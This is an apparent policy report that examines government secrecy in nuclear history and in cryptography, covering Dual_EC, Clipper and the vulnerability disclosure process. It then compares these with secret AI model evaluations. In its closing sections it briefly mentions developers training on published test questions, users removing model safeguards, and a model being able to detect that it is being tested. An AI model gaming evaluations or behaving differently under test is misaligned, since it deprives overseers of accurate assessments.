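Congress rewrote the Act in 1954, mainly so that American companies could build reactors and friendly countries could share the technology. Officials could now release information if it posed no "undue risk". Before, they had to find that release would not harm national security at all. Congress also added "public understanding" to the reasons for sharing information. Weapons information was still secret from the moment it was created, and one agency, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), still controlled it. The AEC also built the bombs, promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety, so it had several reasons to avoid bad news.

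### The 1947 memo on human experiments

Between 1945 and 1947, doctors working for the atomic programme injected 18 hospital patients with plutonium to learn how the body retains it. Few if any of the patients knew what they were being given. In April 1947 Colonel O. G. Haywood wrote to the AEC's office at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, asking staff to classify records of human experiments as secret and to release none that "might have adverse effect on public opinion or result in legal suits".

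Neither of those reasons involves keeping information from an enemy. Haywood's instruction also exempted documents on treating disease with radioactive materials, which would have reflected well on the AEC. No rule stopped Haywood from hiding information for such reasons, though the current classification order forbids it.

Government scientists understood how this research would look. In 1950 Joseph Hamilton, who had taken part in the plutonium work, warned a senior AEC official that a proposed radiation experiment on people would have "a little of the Buchenwald touch", a reference to the Nazi concentration camp. *1950 memo said n experiments were nazi like* (Deseret News, 1993) reports that the memo reached the press through David Egilman, a physician who had investigated such experiments.

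In the 1970s and 1980s, journalists and a congressional subcommittee described the plutonium injections, but without the patients' names the story attracted little attention. In 1993 Eileen Welsome of the Albuquerque Tribune identified several of the patients. Two months later President Clinton set up the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments, which heard from more than 200 members of the public.

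The committee recommended an apology and compensation wherever the government had kept information from subjects or their families to avoid embarrassment or lawsuits. In 1996 the government agreed to pay $4.8 million in compensation for 12 people whom doctors had injected with plutonium or uranium. Nearly all of them had died. In 1997 Clinton ordered stricter rules for classified research on people. Haywood's instruction had worked for so long, more than four decades, that it protected almost everyone responsible.

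### Castle Bravo

On March 1, 1954, the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. The yield was 15 megatons, about a thousand times that of the Hiroshima bomb, while planners had expected about six megatons. Radioactive fallout landed on inhabited islands and on a Japanese fishing boat, the Lucky Dragon. According to the National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014), the military evacuated 236 islanders and 28 Americans.

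The AEC called the test routine. Two weeks later the boat reached port with 23 sick men. The AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, claimed that the boat must have sailed into the danger area, but it had been 14 miles outside. The Navy had drawn the area's boundary to keep foreign observers away, without regard to where fallout might land.

The AEC also refused to reveal what the ash contained. It had a plausible security reason, because specialists could learn something about the bomb from the mix of radioactive substances. But the crew's doctors needed the same information. Yasushi Nishiwaki, a biophysicist in Osaka, asked the AEC for it and never heard back, according to Distillations' *Atomic Tuna* (2026).

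Japanese chemists worked out the answer themselves. In *How Japanese scientists confronted the U.S. and Japanese governments*, Okuaki (2019) describes how about a dozen researchers at the University of Tokyo collected ash from the boat, analysed it day and night, and identified 27 radioactive substances within a month. The AEC's silence delayed the doctors by several weeks but did not keep the secret, because Japanese scientists gave their findings to the newspapers.

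On March 24 the US embassy in Tokyo announced that radioactivity from the test would be completely undetectable in the sea within 500 miles. That summer 22 Japanese scientists surveyed the ocean by ship and found strong contamination 350 miles from Bikini and significant amounts thousands of miles away, carried by currents and concentrated in the food chain.

Okuaki, who draws on the historian Toshihiro Higuchi, thinks the AEC had too little data and declared the sea safe for political reasons, not that it hid measurements of contamination. Secrecy made it easier to declare the sea safe because nobody outside could ask to see the data. State Department officials did hide evidence. In July 1954 they learned that a West Coast cannery had found three radioactive tuna, and decided for the time being not to tell even their own embassy in Tokyo.

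Nishiwaki took the Japanese data to Europe. At a conference in Belgium, he gave a memo on the ash to Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who had left the wartime bomb project. Rotblat calculated that the bomb had produced far more fallout than he had expected, although advocates had presented hydrogen bombs as relatively clean. Yamazaki (2013), in *Reporting to Europe the suffering from radiation exposure*, describes how Rotblat then told the philosopher Bertrand Russell about this. This led to the Russell-Einstein Manifesto of 1955, which warned that nuclear war could end human life.

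In the United States, the physicist Ralph Lapp used only unclassified information to estimate the danger to people far from an explosion. His article appeared in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in February 1955, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Fall-Out* (1955) summarised it that month. Lapp put the danger zone from one bomb at about 10,000 square miles. He estimated that 28 bombs could make uninhabitable an area where 50 million Americans lived.

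About a week later, and 50 weeks after the test, the AEC published its own figures. Strauss (1955), in *The Effects of High-Yield Nuclear Explosions*, described a contaminated area about 220 miles long and up to 40 miles wide. An ellipse of that size covers

π × 110 × 20 ≈ 6,900 square miles

which is close to the AEC's own figure of about 7,000. Lapp's estimate was roughly 40% higher. That is impressively close for someone without access to the measurements, especially since the two estimates may not have used the same level of radiation to mark the edge of the zone. Lapp's article may have hurried the AEC, but it can't take all the credit, because Strauss had said in December that his staff were working on the subject.

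The AEC's report also contained advice that would have been useful much earlier. Sheltering in an ordinary basement would cut radiation to about a tenth of the outdoor level, and a cellar under three feet of earth would cut it to about one five-thousandth. It is hard to see how an enemy could have used this advice, but American families and civil defence planners went without the Bravo findings for almost a year while their government prepared for nuclear war.

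Openness after the test could not have prevented all of the harm, because some of it came from ignorance. The AEC had believed that most fallout from a very large bomb would stay high in the atmosphere and lose much of its radioactivity before coming down. Outside scientists might have questioned that assumption if they had known about it before the test, but they might also have missed the error.

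Bravo led to protests around the world and helped bring about the 1963 treaty that ended American, British and Soviet tests in the atmosphere. The United States paid Japan $2 million in January 1955, but the exposed islanders received nothing until the mid-1960s. In March 1958, an AEC official sought agreement to delay a book about the islanders' injuries until around August, without proposing to classify it (Salisbury, 1958, *Publication of Book on Medical Effects of Irradiation of Marshallese*). The AEC was about to begin another series of tests, and he had asked a colleague whether the book would harm world opinion of the tests.

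### The reactor study that came out worse

In 1957 the AEC did publish WASH-740, its first estimate of what a severe reactor accident could do. The report soon became a favourite of the industry's critics. In 1964 the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy asked for an update. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, refuting WASH-740 had become a priority.

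The new estimates were much worse, because reactors had grown and produced more radioactive material. The Environment & Society Portal's *The Brookhaven Report (WASH-740)* gives both sets of upper figures:

| Estimated harm | 1957 report | 1965 update |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 3,400 | 45,000 |
| Injuries | 43,000 | 100,000 |
| Property damage | $7 billion | $17 billion |

The AEC hoped that a low probability would put these numbers in context and hired a contractor to estimate one. The contractor concluded that a major accident would happen no more than once in 500 years of reactor operation. This offered little reassurance, because a country with 1,000 reactors could still have up to two major accidents a year. The estimate was only an upper limit, and the actual risk could have been far lower, but the industry had too little operating experience to support a tighter one.

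The AEC never issued the update. In 1965 its chairman, Glenn Seaborg, told the Joint Committee that the damage could be substantially greater than in the 1957 report, but didn't give the new figures. WISE International, a group that campaigns against nuclear power, says the AEC withheld the update because it feared public opposition to new reactors. WISE credits the Union of Concerned Scientists, a nonprofit critical of the AEC, with forcing the release of the records in 1973 through a FOIA request. FOIA took effect only in 1967, so for the first two years outsiders had no comparable legal right to the records.

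With the new figures, outsiders could have pressed in 1965 for a serious study of accident probabilities, when utilities were about to order dozens of large reactors. Officials could reasonably have worried that a worst-case death toll would mislead people who did not know how unlikely such an accident was, but they had already published such a toll in 1957.

The AEC began such a study in 1972, and it appeared in 1975. Outside reviewers found that the study greatly understated the uncertainty in its estimates. The government withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary in January 1979, two months before a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down.

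### The emergency cooling hearings

If a large pipe breaks in a reactor, an emergency cooling system is supposed to flood the core with water before the fuel melts. In early 1971 engineers in Idaho tested such a system on a small, electrically heated model of a core. Most of the emergency water flowed out through the break without reaching the core.

The AEC issued interim safety criteria that June. When local opponents began to challenge them in licensing cases for individual plants, the AEC moved the dispute into one national hearing, which opened in January 1972. The participants were the AEC's regulatory staff, the four American reactor manufacturers, a group of utilities, and a coalition of 60 citizens' groups (Ford and Kendall 1974). Daniel Ford and Henry Kendall advised the coalition for the Union of Concerned Scientists. The hearing board consisted of AEC employees and was hardly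 independent, but the citizens' groups could question witnesses under oath.

The Idaho results were already known by then, but the public had not seen how many of the government's own specialists doubted the criteria. Engineers from the AEC's Oak Ridge laboratory testified that they did not trust the calculations used to show that the cooling systems would work. One of them, Philip Rittenhouse, named other experts who shared these doubts. Ford and Kendall also used internal AEC documents, some of which staff had leaked to them.

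In December 1973 the AEC adopted stricter criteria, including a lower limit on how hot the fuel's metal casing could get, but it did not close any plants over the issue. A federal appeals court upheld the AEC's refusal to shut down 20 plants or reduce their output (Environmental Law Reporter, *Nader v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, 1975). Congress abolished the AEC in 1974 and gave safety regulation to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission so that the same officials would no longer both promote and police the industry.

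The dissenters may have overestimated the danger. The AEC had diverted money from a larger cooling experiment to developing a new type of reactor, and the experiment's nuclear tests did not begin until 1978. In those tests, the fuel stayed cooler than the calculations had predicted. But nobody could have known this in 1972, and the hearing showed that the AEC was more confident in public than its evidence justified. A secret review by the same board would probably have left that confidence unchallenged.

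### Can the government silence a private author?

In 1979 The Progressive, a small political magazine, planned to publish an article by Howard Morland about how hydrogen bombs work. Morland had no security clearance and said all his information came from unclassified sources. The government argued that the article still contained Restricted Data, because the Atomic Energy Act covered such information regardless of its source.

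Judge Robert Warren temporarily barred publication on March 9, according to the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin's opinion in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979), and granted a preliminary injunction on March 26. He reasoned that a wrong ruling against the magazine would violate its First Amendment rights, but a wrong ruling against the government "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation", as the First Amendment Encyclopedia quotes him.

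This argument is risky when it rests on the size of the harms alone. If p is the chance that an article leads to catastrophe, H is the harm of the catastrophe and L is the loss from banning a harmless article, a ban makes sense when

pH > (1 − p)L

If H is a million times L, a chance of about one in a million is enough. Almost any article about nuclear weapons would fail that test, so a judge has to ask how likely the harm is. Warren's better argument was that he saw no plausible reason the public needed the technical details to debate nuclear policy. That makes L small for this article, though L would be much larger for one about fallout or reactor accidents.

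A trial judge had blocked Morland's article for about six months, but the ban stopped working that September, when another newspaper published similar information and the government dropped the case. The Progressive printed the article in November. No appeals court ever ruled on whether the Constitution allows the government to treat private authors' work as secret from the moment it is written.

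Physics Today's *The conundrums of atomic secrecy* raises another question about the case: whether the government gave the secret away by trying to suppress it. By going to court, officials in effect confirmed that the article was worth suppressing.

Nuclear secrecy law has restricted more research and writing than the number of lawsuits suggests, because most people have complied without being sued. In 1950 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) asked Scientific American to cut parts of an article on the hydrogen bomb by the physicist Hans Bethe. The magazine deleted them and destroyed 3,000 printed copies. In the 1960s the AEC asked four companies to stop private research on enriching uranium, and all four did. Quist describes The Progressive as the only private party the government has sued for refusing to comply, and the government abandoned that lawsuit.

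### What secrecy plausibly achieved

The best case for nuclear secrecy may come from 1940, before the law existed, when American physicists withheld a measurement showing that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists got a similar measurement wrong and turned to heavy water, which they could never obtain in sufficient quantity. Publishing the American result might have corrected their mistake. Some historians find this case weaker, because at least one German physicist realised that impurities had spoiled the result, and officials may have chosen heavy water partly because of cost.

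Withholding research also revealed information. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing on fission. He concluded that the United States was working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin about it.

Wartime secrecy also caused problems inside the project. General Leslie Groves, who ran it, allowed workers to know only what they needed for their own tasks. Quist reports that this restriction caused a significant delay in at least one case. The restriction also allegedly nearly caused an accidental chain reaction at a uranium plant in Oak Ridge, where staff would not have known what made the material dangerous.

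After the war, spies gave much of what the 1946 Act was meant to protect to Soviet scientists, who tested their first bomb in 1949. Secrecy may have slowed countries with weaker intelligence services, but an American experiment in the 1960s suggests it could not have done so for long. The weapons laboratory at Livermore asked a few young physicists with no access to weapons secrets to design a bomb from public information. In less than three years, they produced a design that experts considered credible. They did not have to obtain nuclear material, which has been the harder problem for most countries.

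Historian Alex Wellerstein's *Restricted Data* (2021) shows that officials never settled what counted as a nuclear secret. Scientists and officials argued over it from the beginning and changed their minds as circumstances changed. Physics World highlights Wellerstein's point that the definition in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 was far more sweeping than it might seem. The Federation of American Scientists' review of the book calls the government's power over privately created information constitutionally questionable.

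A defender of secrecy could fairly object that a history can't show how many countries would have built bombs under a looser policy. Only nine have them today, far fewer than President Kennedy feared in 1963. But treaties, alliances and controls on nuclear material also restrained governments, so the effect of secrecy is very hard to isolate.

The known cases of officials hiding risks are also a biased sample. Historians can study only the secrets that came out, which may have been worse, or just harder to keep, than the others. They can tell that abuses happened but not how common they were. In the known cases, the government could have published most of what outsiders needed, including the reactor estimates, the shelter advice and the patients' records (without their names), and still kept its bomb designs secret. The composition of the Bravo ash was the only hard case, because the same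 facts were useful to both doctors and foreign weapons scientists.

### Where the comparison with AI holds and fails

The nuclear cases are most relevant to AI where officials withheld unclassified information. NIST did not publish its 2024 red-teaming report, apparently for much the same reason the AEC did not publish the reactor update, fear of the reaction. The U.S. government also has a milder version of the AEC's conflict of interest, because it tests American models while trying to keep American companies ahead of China.

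Delayed disclosure would matter more for AI than it did for nuclear power. When the AEC released its 1965 reactor estimates eight years late, many of the reactors covered were still running or under construction. An AI evaluation released eight years late would describe a model nobody had used for years.

Some AI secrets are more dangerous to reveal than their nuclear equivalents. Someone who learns how to get past a model's safeguards may need only an internet connection to do it, while someone with a bomb design still needed uranium or plutonium, which governments guard. The nuclear record is therefore a poor argument for publishing working attack techniques.

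The comparison with AI is weakest on who owns the knowledge. The 1946 Act created what the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *The Formative Years of Nuclear Regulation, 1946-62* calls a virtual government monopoly. The government paid for most nuclear research, and nearly everyone who did it worked for the government or a contractor, so secrecy could hide both the technology and the official view of its dangers. Frontier AI models, by contrast, are built by private companies. Nothing in a model is automatically classified when it is created, except nuclear weapons information, and more than a billion people use AI.

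Classifying the NSA's benchmark therefore hides the government's assessment of a model more than it hides the model's abilities. Outsiders measuring a released model are in much the same position as the Tokyo chemists, who had the ash but no help from the AEC. Today's outsiders can run their own tests and publish the results, though the model's safeguards may keep them from seeing everything it can do.

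They can't do this with an unreleased model unless its developer gives them access.

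## What did secrecy in cryptography and cybersecurity cost?

The NSA was judging technology for public use decades before Executive Order 14409 gave it responsibility for the secret threshold for frontier models. It helped strengthen one national encryption standard and very probably put a back door, a hidden way to read protected data, into another. The two cases looked alike to outsiders at first, because in both the agency had influenced technical choices that nobody would explain.

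People had good reason to be suspicious. An unbreakable cipher helps the NSA protect American communications but hinders its other job, which is breaking foreign codes.

### The Data Encryption Standard

In 1973 the National Bureau of Standards, which later became NIST, invited designs for a cipher to protect unclassified data. IBM submitted one and the NSA evaluated it. The bureau published the algorithm for comment in 1975 and adopted it in 1977 as the Data Encryption Standard (DES), and banks around the world came to depend on it.

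Anyone could read the algorithm, but IBM and the NSA would not fully explain its design. Critics objected to the key, the secret number that locks and unlocks a message. It was 56 bits long, while an earlier IBM cipher had used 128. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University calculated in 1977 what it would take to try every key. A machine with a million chips, each testing a million keys a second, would need

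2⁵⁶ / 10¹² ≈ 72,000 seconds, or 20 hours

They estimated that it would cost $20 million, which a large intelligence agency could afford.

Critics also distrusted the S-boxes, eight tables that replace each group of six bits with a group of four. The rest of the cipher is mathematically simple, so the cipher's strength depends on these tables. Hellman's group found patterns in them that it could not explain, and some researchers suspected a back door. The Senate Intelligence Committee reported in 1978 that the NSA had persuaded IBM to accept a shorter key and had indirectly helped with the S-boxes. It also concluded that the NSA had not tampered with the design, but the full report was classified, so sceptics could not check the findings.

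The explanation took more than a decade to emerge. In 1990 the Israeli cryptographers Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published a new method of attack, differential cryptanalysis, in which an attacker encrypts pairs of messages and studies how the differences between them spread. It worked well against several ciphers but surprisingly badly against DES, and Biham and Shamir found that even small changes to the S-boxes could make DES much weaker. In 1994 Don Coppersmith, one of the IBM designers, revealed that his team had known about the method by 1974 and had chosen the S-boxes to resist it. The NSA also knew about it, and after talking to the agency, IBM had kept its reasons secret because they would have disclosed the method.

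The S-boxes therefore made the cipher stronger, contrary to what critics had suspected, but the critics were right that the key was too short. According to a declassified NSA history, the agency had wanted only 48 bits and compromised on 56. Diffie and Hellman's machine could have tried every 48-bit key in under five minutes. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a DES key in 56 hours. Outsiders could measure this weakness from the start because the key length was public.

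Keeping differential cryptanalysis secret also hurt people who never used DES. Designers elsewhere kept producing ciphers that the technique could break, such as FEAL, which the Japanese company NTT introduced in 1987. The NSA may have counted this as a benefit, since foreign governments' ciphers were probably vulnerable too.

By contrast, NIST chose the replacement for DES through an open competition from 1997 to 2000, in which 15 teams published and justified their designs and attacked one another's work. In 2003 the US government approved the winning cipher, the work of two Belgians, for protecting Top Secret information, even though its design was public.

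### Reviewing academic papers before publication

Diffie and Hellman were part of a new academic field that worried the NSA. In 1976 they described public-key cryptography, which lets two people communicate secretly without first meeting to agree on a key. A team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) soon found a practical method, now called RSA.

In July 1977 an NSA employee, writing as a private citizen, warned a professional society that discussing cryptography research at international conferences might break arms export rules. MIT stopped mailing copies of the RSA paper for several months while lawyers considered the risk. In 1978 the government imposed secrecy orders on two cipher inventions, one by George Davida, a Wisconsin professor, and the other by a group in Seattle. It withdrew both orders after public protests.

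The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, said that year that he wanted powers over cryptography like those the Energy Department had over atomic research. Such powers would have created something like the Restricted Data category for mathematics. But the Justice Department had already advised in May that using the export rules to stop private researchers from publishing cryptographic ideas was unconstitutional.

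Inman settled for less than he had sought. In 1981 a study group organised by the American Council on Education recommended that authors voluntarily send papers to the NSA before publication, although Davida, a member, dissented. Some researchers took part, and the agency seldom asked for changes, but others ignored the arrangement and it faded.

The voluntary system probably did little harm, but mandatory review could have done a great deal. British government mathematicians had invented public-key cryptography in secret by the early 1970s, but the public didn't learn of their work until 1997, and in that time it protected no ordinary person's data. The academic version became the basis of secure shopping and banking on the internet. A reviewer in 1977 who thought only about foreign governments' codes would have had a sensible reason to stop the academic work, and could not have known what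 the public would lose.

### The Clipper chip

In April 1993 the Clinton administration announced the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls with a secret NSA cipher called Skipjack. Two government agencies would each hold half of every chip's key. Police with legal authority could obtain both halves and listen to the calls.

People would have to trust a cipher they could not see, so the government asked five outside experts to examine it. They included Walter Tuchman, who had led IBM's work on DES, and David Maher of AT&T, which was to sell the first Clipper telephones. They met for three days that June, ran some tests, and relied on the NSA's own earlier evaluation for much of the rest. Their interim report in July said there was no significant risk that anyone would find a shortcut through the cipher. As for trying every key, Skipjack's had 80 bits. Each extra bit doubles the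 work, so if the cost of computing halved every 18 months, Skipjack would become as easy to break as DES already was only after

(80 − 56) × 1.5 = 36 years

The panel examined the cipher and postponed its review of the system around it. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, tested prototype cards that used the same system. Every message carried a data field that let police identify the chip and recover the key, and the receiving chip checked this field before decrypting. Blaze found that the check was too short. A computer could keep trying false fields until one passed, which took about 42 minutes on average. Two people could then use the government's strong cipher without police being able to recover the key.

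Blaze had shown that the system could fail at its main purpose. He had not seen the secret cipher, Skipjack, and needed only a working device and permission to publish. He had not broken Skipjack, and the delay made the trick awkward for phone calls.

The NSA declassified Skipjack in June 1998. Biham, Shamir and three colleagues posted their first observations about a day later. Within months, Biham, Shamir and one of those colleagues, Alex Biryukov, had an attack on 31 of the cipher's 32 rounds, the repeated steps that scramble the data. The attack was only slightly faster than trying every key, and nobody has published a practical attack on all 32 rounds, so as far as anyone knows, the five experts were right about the cipher. But the public learned more about its margin of safety from a few months of open study than from five years of relying on their word.

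Clipper devices sold poorly, mainly because people didn't want the government to hold their encryption keys. In 1996 a National Research Council committee reviewed encryption policy and concluded that the public could debate the policy reasonably without knowing the classified arguments. Thirteen of the committee's 16 members had security clearances and had heard those arguments.

### Dual_EC_DRBG

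The most damaging case concerns the random numbers that encryption software needs to make keys. Anyone who can predict these numbers can work out the keys. In 2006 NIST published a standard containing four methods for generating them. One, Dual_EC_DRBG, came from the NSA. It was very slow and depended on two fixed constants whose origin the standard did not explain.

At a conference in August 2007, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft showed that whoever chose the constants could also have kept a secret number that linked them. That person could use the number and a short stretch of the generator's output to predict what came next. Nobody without the number could tell whether it existed. Shumow and Ferguson did not accuse the NSA of having it.

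NIST had received a warning in 2004, when one of its cryptographers, John Kelsey, asked a contractor where one of the constants had come from. The contractor replied that the NSA had rejected a way of generating it that would have been easier to trust, and that he wasn't allowed to discuss this publicly. NIST kept the algorithm and let users generate their own constants, but products needed the official ones to get government certification.

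Dual_EC remained a standard for six years after the 2007 warning. In September 2013 newspapers reported, based on documents Edward Snowden leaked, that the NSA had worked to weaken encryption standards and had become the sole editor of the Dual_EC standard. NIST then advised people to stop using it. That December Reuters reported that the NSA had paid the security company RSA $10 million in a deal that made Dual_EC the default in one of RSA's products. RSA denied knowingly weakening anything. NIST withdrew the method in April 2014.

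In July 2014, seven outside experts taking part in NIST's own review found that NIST had too few cryptographers and had relied too heavily on the NSA. They recommended that NIST keep taking the NSA's advice but have enough expertise to reject it. The following year the NSA's research director, Michael Wertheimer, called the agency's continued support for the method after 2007 regrettable. The NSA has never publicly admitted to a back door, and no public document proves that it held the secret number.

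Someone else may have exploited the weakness. In 2015 Juniper Networks announced that it had found unauthorised code in its firewalls, the devices that guard a network's connections. Outside researchers found that the firewalls used Dual_EC and that somebody had replaced Juniper's version of one constant in 2012. Whoever made the change could probably decrypt private traffic from customers' networks without the NSA's secret, because the firewalls were designed in a way that let one number unlock that traffic.

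### How the government decides whether to disclose software flaws

The NSA also has to choose between its two jobs when it discovers a flaw in widely used software. It can tell the manufacturer, so that everyone can get a fix, or it can keep quiet and use the flaw to spy, though criminals and foreign governments may find it too. The government makes these decisions through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP), where "equities" means the competing interests.

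An agency that finds or buys a previously unknown flaw submits it to a secretariat run by the NSA and recommends either disclosing it or keeping it secret. Other agencies have five business days to object. Unresolved disputes go to a board with members from ten departments and agencies, including the CIA, Commerce and Homeland Security. The board can decide by majority vote. It weighs how many people use the product, how likely others are to find the flaw, and how useful the flaw is for intelligence. If the board favours disclosure, the government aims to tell the manufacturer within seven business days. Otherwise the board reconsiders the decision each year.

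Until 2014, the public knew little about how the US government decided which software flaws to keep secret. That year Bloomberg reported that the NSA had known about Heartbleed, a serious flaw in software that protects web traffic, which the agency denied. Michael Daniel, then the White House cybersecurity coordinator, described the questions officials ask before keeping a flaw secret. The Electronic Frontier Foundation sued for the written policy under FOIA and got a heavily redacted copy in 2015. In November 2017 the White House published a detailed charter, and this did no obvious damage to intelligence work. The charter is a good precedent for publishing how a programme works while keeping its individual decisions secret.

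The charter followed the theft of EternalBlue, a hacking tool the NSA had built around a flaw in Microsoft Windows. According to the Washington Post, the agency used the tool for more than five years and gained unusually valuable intelligence. It warned Microsoft about the flaw only after learning of the theft.

| Date in 2017 | Event |
|---|---|
| March 14 | Microsoft releases a repair |
| April 14 | A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers publishes the tool |
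| May 12 | WannaCry, a malicious program that uses it, begins to spread |
| June 27 | NotPetya, another program that uses it, begins to spread |

WannaCry hit more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and disrupted at least a third of England's NHS trusts. A White House official later put the damage from NotPetya at $10 billion. The American and British governments blamed North Korea for WannaCry and Russia's military for NotPetya. *Auditing the Government's Vulnerability Stockpile* (2024), a law review article, uses the two attacks to illustrate how interests conflict when the government exploits software flaws.

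If the NSA had told Microsoft about the flaw when it found it, WannaCry's victims would have had years to install the patch. Earlier disclosure still would not have stopped all the damage, because many victims hadn't installed the patch when WannaCry spread, 59 days after Microsoft released it. The public record doesn't show whether the board ever considered this flaw.

Keeping a flaw also gets riskier with time. Two studies from 2017 disagree about how often somebody else finds the same one. Researchers at RAND, a policy research organisation, estimated 5.7% a year for one collection of flaws, while a Harvard group estimated 15% to 20% for others. If the yearly chance is r and stays constant, the chance that someone finds a flaw within five years is

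1 − (1 − r)⁵

That is about 25% at RAND's rate and 56% at a rate of 15% a year. AI probably raises the rate, because many people can now run the same models over the same code.

The first official count of disclosures appeared as the Biden administration was ending. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix* says that the government disclosed 39 flaws in fiscal year 2023. Of these, 29 were new submissions and ten were reconsidered from earlier years, so the government had apparently kept those ten secret for a time. It did not know how many of the 39 flaws manufacturers had fixed.

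Readers can't calculate the share of flaws that the government keeps secret, because the number submitted is in a classified report. The law requires that report to go to the intelligence committees every year, according to a copy of the law on congress.wiki. In 2015 the NSA said it had historically disclosed 91% of the flaws that went through its own review. If that rate still applied, 29 new disclosures would imply about three flaws kept secret, but if it had fallen to 50%, they would imply 29.

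Some flaws never reach the board. Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* says that the classified report also counts flaws that officials excluded from review. In 2016 the FBI paid a contractor to unlock an attacker's iPhone and then said it could not submit the flaw for review because it hadn't bought the technical details. Under the 2017 charter, agreements with companies or foreign partners can limit what the government may disclose.

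This exception could matter for AI testing. A model under review might find a new flaw in real software, so the government would know about it before the manufacturer did. But Executive Order 14409 allows nondisclosure requirements on the models that developers hand over. If those requirements extend to what the models find, agencies may not be free to disclose the flaw. Outsiders can't check whether they do, because the terms are in the unpublished framework.

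### GOLD EAGLE

AI is also producing far more reports of flaws than software makers can easily handle. Section 2(d) of the order (Federal Register) directed the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. It would coordinate the search for flaws, check whether reported flaws are real, and help distribute fixes. The White House (2026) announced the clearinghouse in July as GOLD EAGLE and said it was already receiving reports, but did not name the participating companies.

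Reports arrive through a platform run by Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. At the launch, officials were still designing a way to share details of flaws with the people who needed them without leaks, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. The theft of EternalBlue had shown how much harm a single stolen flaw can do, and the clearinghouse would hold many. Katie Moussouris, a specialist in disclosing software flaws, asked in Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) why attackers would hack a thousand projects if they could "hit the bug jackpot all in one place".

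The clearinghouse has a much better case for secrecy than the voluntary framework does, because a report of a software flaw helps attackers until users install the repair. Under the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, companies can give the government information about cyber threats, which can include software flaws. Agencies must withhold this information from the public "without discretion", according to the text on govinfo, even if they want to release it in answer to a FOIA request. State open-records laws don't apply either, and regulators generally may not use the information against the company that shared it.

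The Act also lets agencies use a report only for listed purposes, such as defending networks, responding to threats of death or serious harm, and prosecuting certain crimes. Spying on foreign computers is not one of them. Congress was evidently wary of the NSA, because it let the President set up an additional channel for receiving reports but barred the Defense Department, including the NSA, from running it. The NSA can still see some of the reports, since the Act requires agencies to share them with one another. Nobody has said publicly how officials would stop a flaw reported for repair from reaching the NSA's hackers first.

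The Act's secrecy covers threat information and defensive measures. It doesn't obviously cover the list of participants, the conditions for joining or the legal basis for the programme. The government had disclosed none of these when Protect Democracy sued in September. Companies are also uncertain about what the Act covers. The law firm Wiley's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026) advised clients to check whether the Act protects everything they might do through GOLD EAGLE, and suggested using contracts to fill any gaps. According to GovCIO Media's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense*, the programme's success depends on whether companies trust it enough to share what they find. Publishing the terms might therefore bring in more reports.

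A senior official said at the launch that the programme would be "fundamentally challenged" without the Act. The Act keeps coming close to expiring. It lapsed for about six weeks in 2025, and a temporary extension now runs to December 11, 2026. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* that banks and utilities want Congress to extend it through 2035. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, is blocking a long renewal until it includes limits on government pressure over online speech. Michael Daniel, who now leads an alliance of security companies, told Roll Call (*Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026) that sharing hadn't changed much, but that uncertainty about the law might be discouraging newcomers. He also thought the law's definitions needed updating for AI.

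Even people who favour GOLD EAGLE can't yet tell whether it works. Moussouris wanted the Treasury to record a baseline now, such as the average repair time, so that someone could measure improvement later. The Treasury could publish such averages without revealing any unfixed flaw.

### How far the comparison with AI testing goes

Suspicion of the NSA was misplaced for the S-boxes in DES but justified for the constants in Dual_EC, so how suspicious a secret assessment looks is a poor guide to whether it is sound. The same difficulty arises when the NSA says that a model is below its threshold. Its secret benchmark might be excellent, and hiding the reasons for the design might protect knowledge of foreign hacking methods, as silence about the S-boxes kept differential cryptanalysis secret, but outsiders can't distinguish that benchmark from a poor one.

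The balance of authority between NIST and the NSA is worse for outside scrutiny of frontier models than it was for cryptography. NIST made the final decision on Dual_EC and could have rejected the NSA's advice, though it lacked the staff and perhaps the confidence. With frontier models, the NSA makes the final decision and NIST only advises. The NSA may also have its own interest in these models, because one that is good at hacking could be useful for its operations.

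Clipper resembles AI testing more closely than the other cases do, because the experts approved one component and another failed. A review could likewise measure a model's hacking ability correctly without testing how easily a user can remove its safeguards.

The case for publishing everything about a cipher except its key doesn't carry over to AI tests. Cryptographers follow Auguste Kerckhoffs's 1883 rule that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Users can easily replace a stolen key and keep the same cipher. A test of an AI model can't be divided as cleanly into public and secret parts, because developers can train on published questions and some questions are dangerous in themselves. Testers could partly follow the rule by keeping the questions secret and replacing them often, while publishing the method and scoring rules. But experts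 can take months to build a good new test of hacking, whereas a computer generates a new key almost instantly.

Ciphers are also easier to study than AI models because they don't change. In 1990, Biham and Shamir could analyse exactly the algorithm that IBM had finished in the 1970s, and anyone could repeat their work. A developer may update or retire a hosted model within months. Models also behave less consistently than ciphers. A cipher always gives the same output for the same message and key, and it can't detect that someone is testing it.

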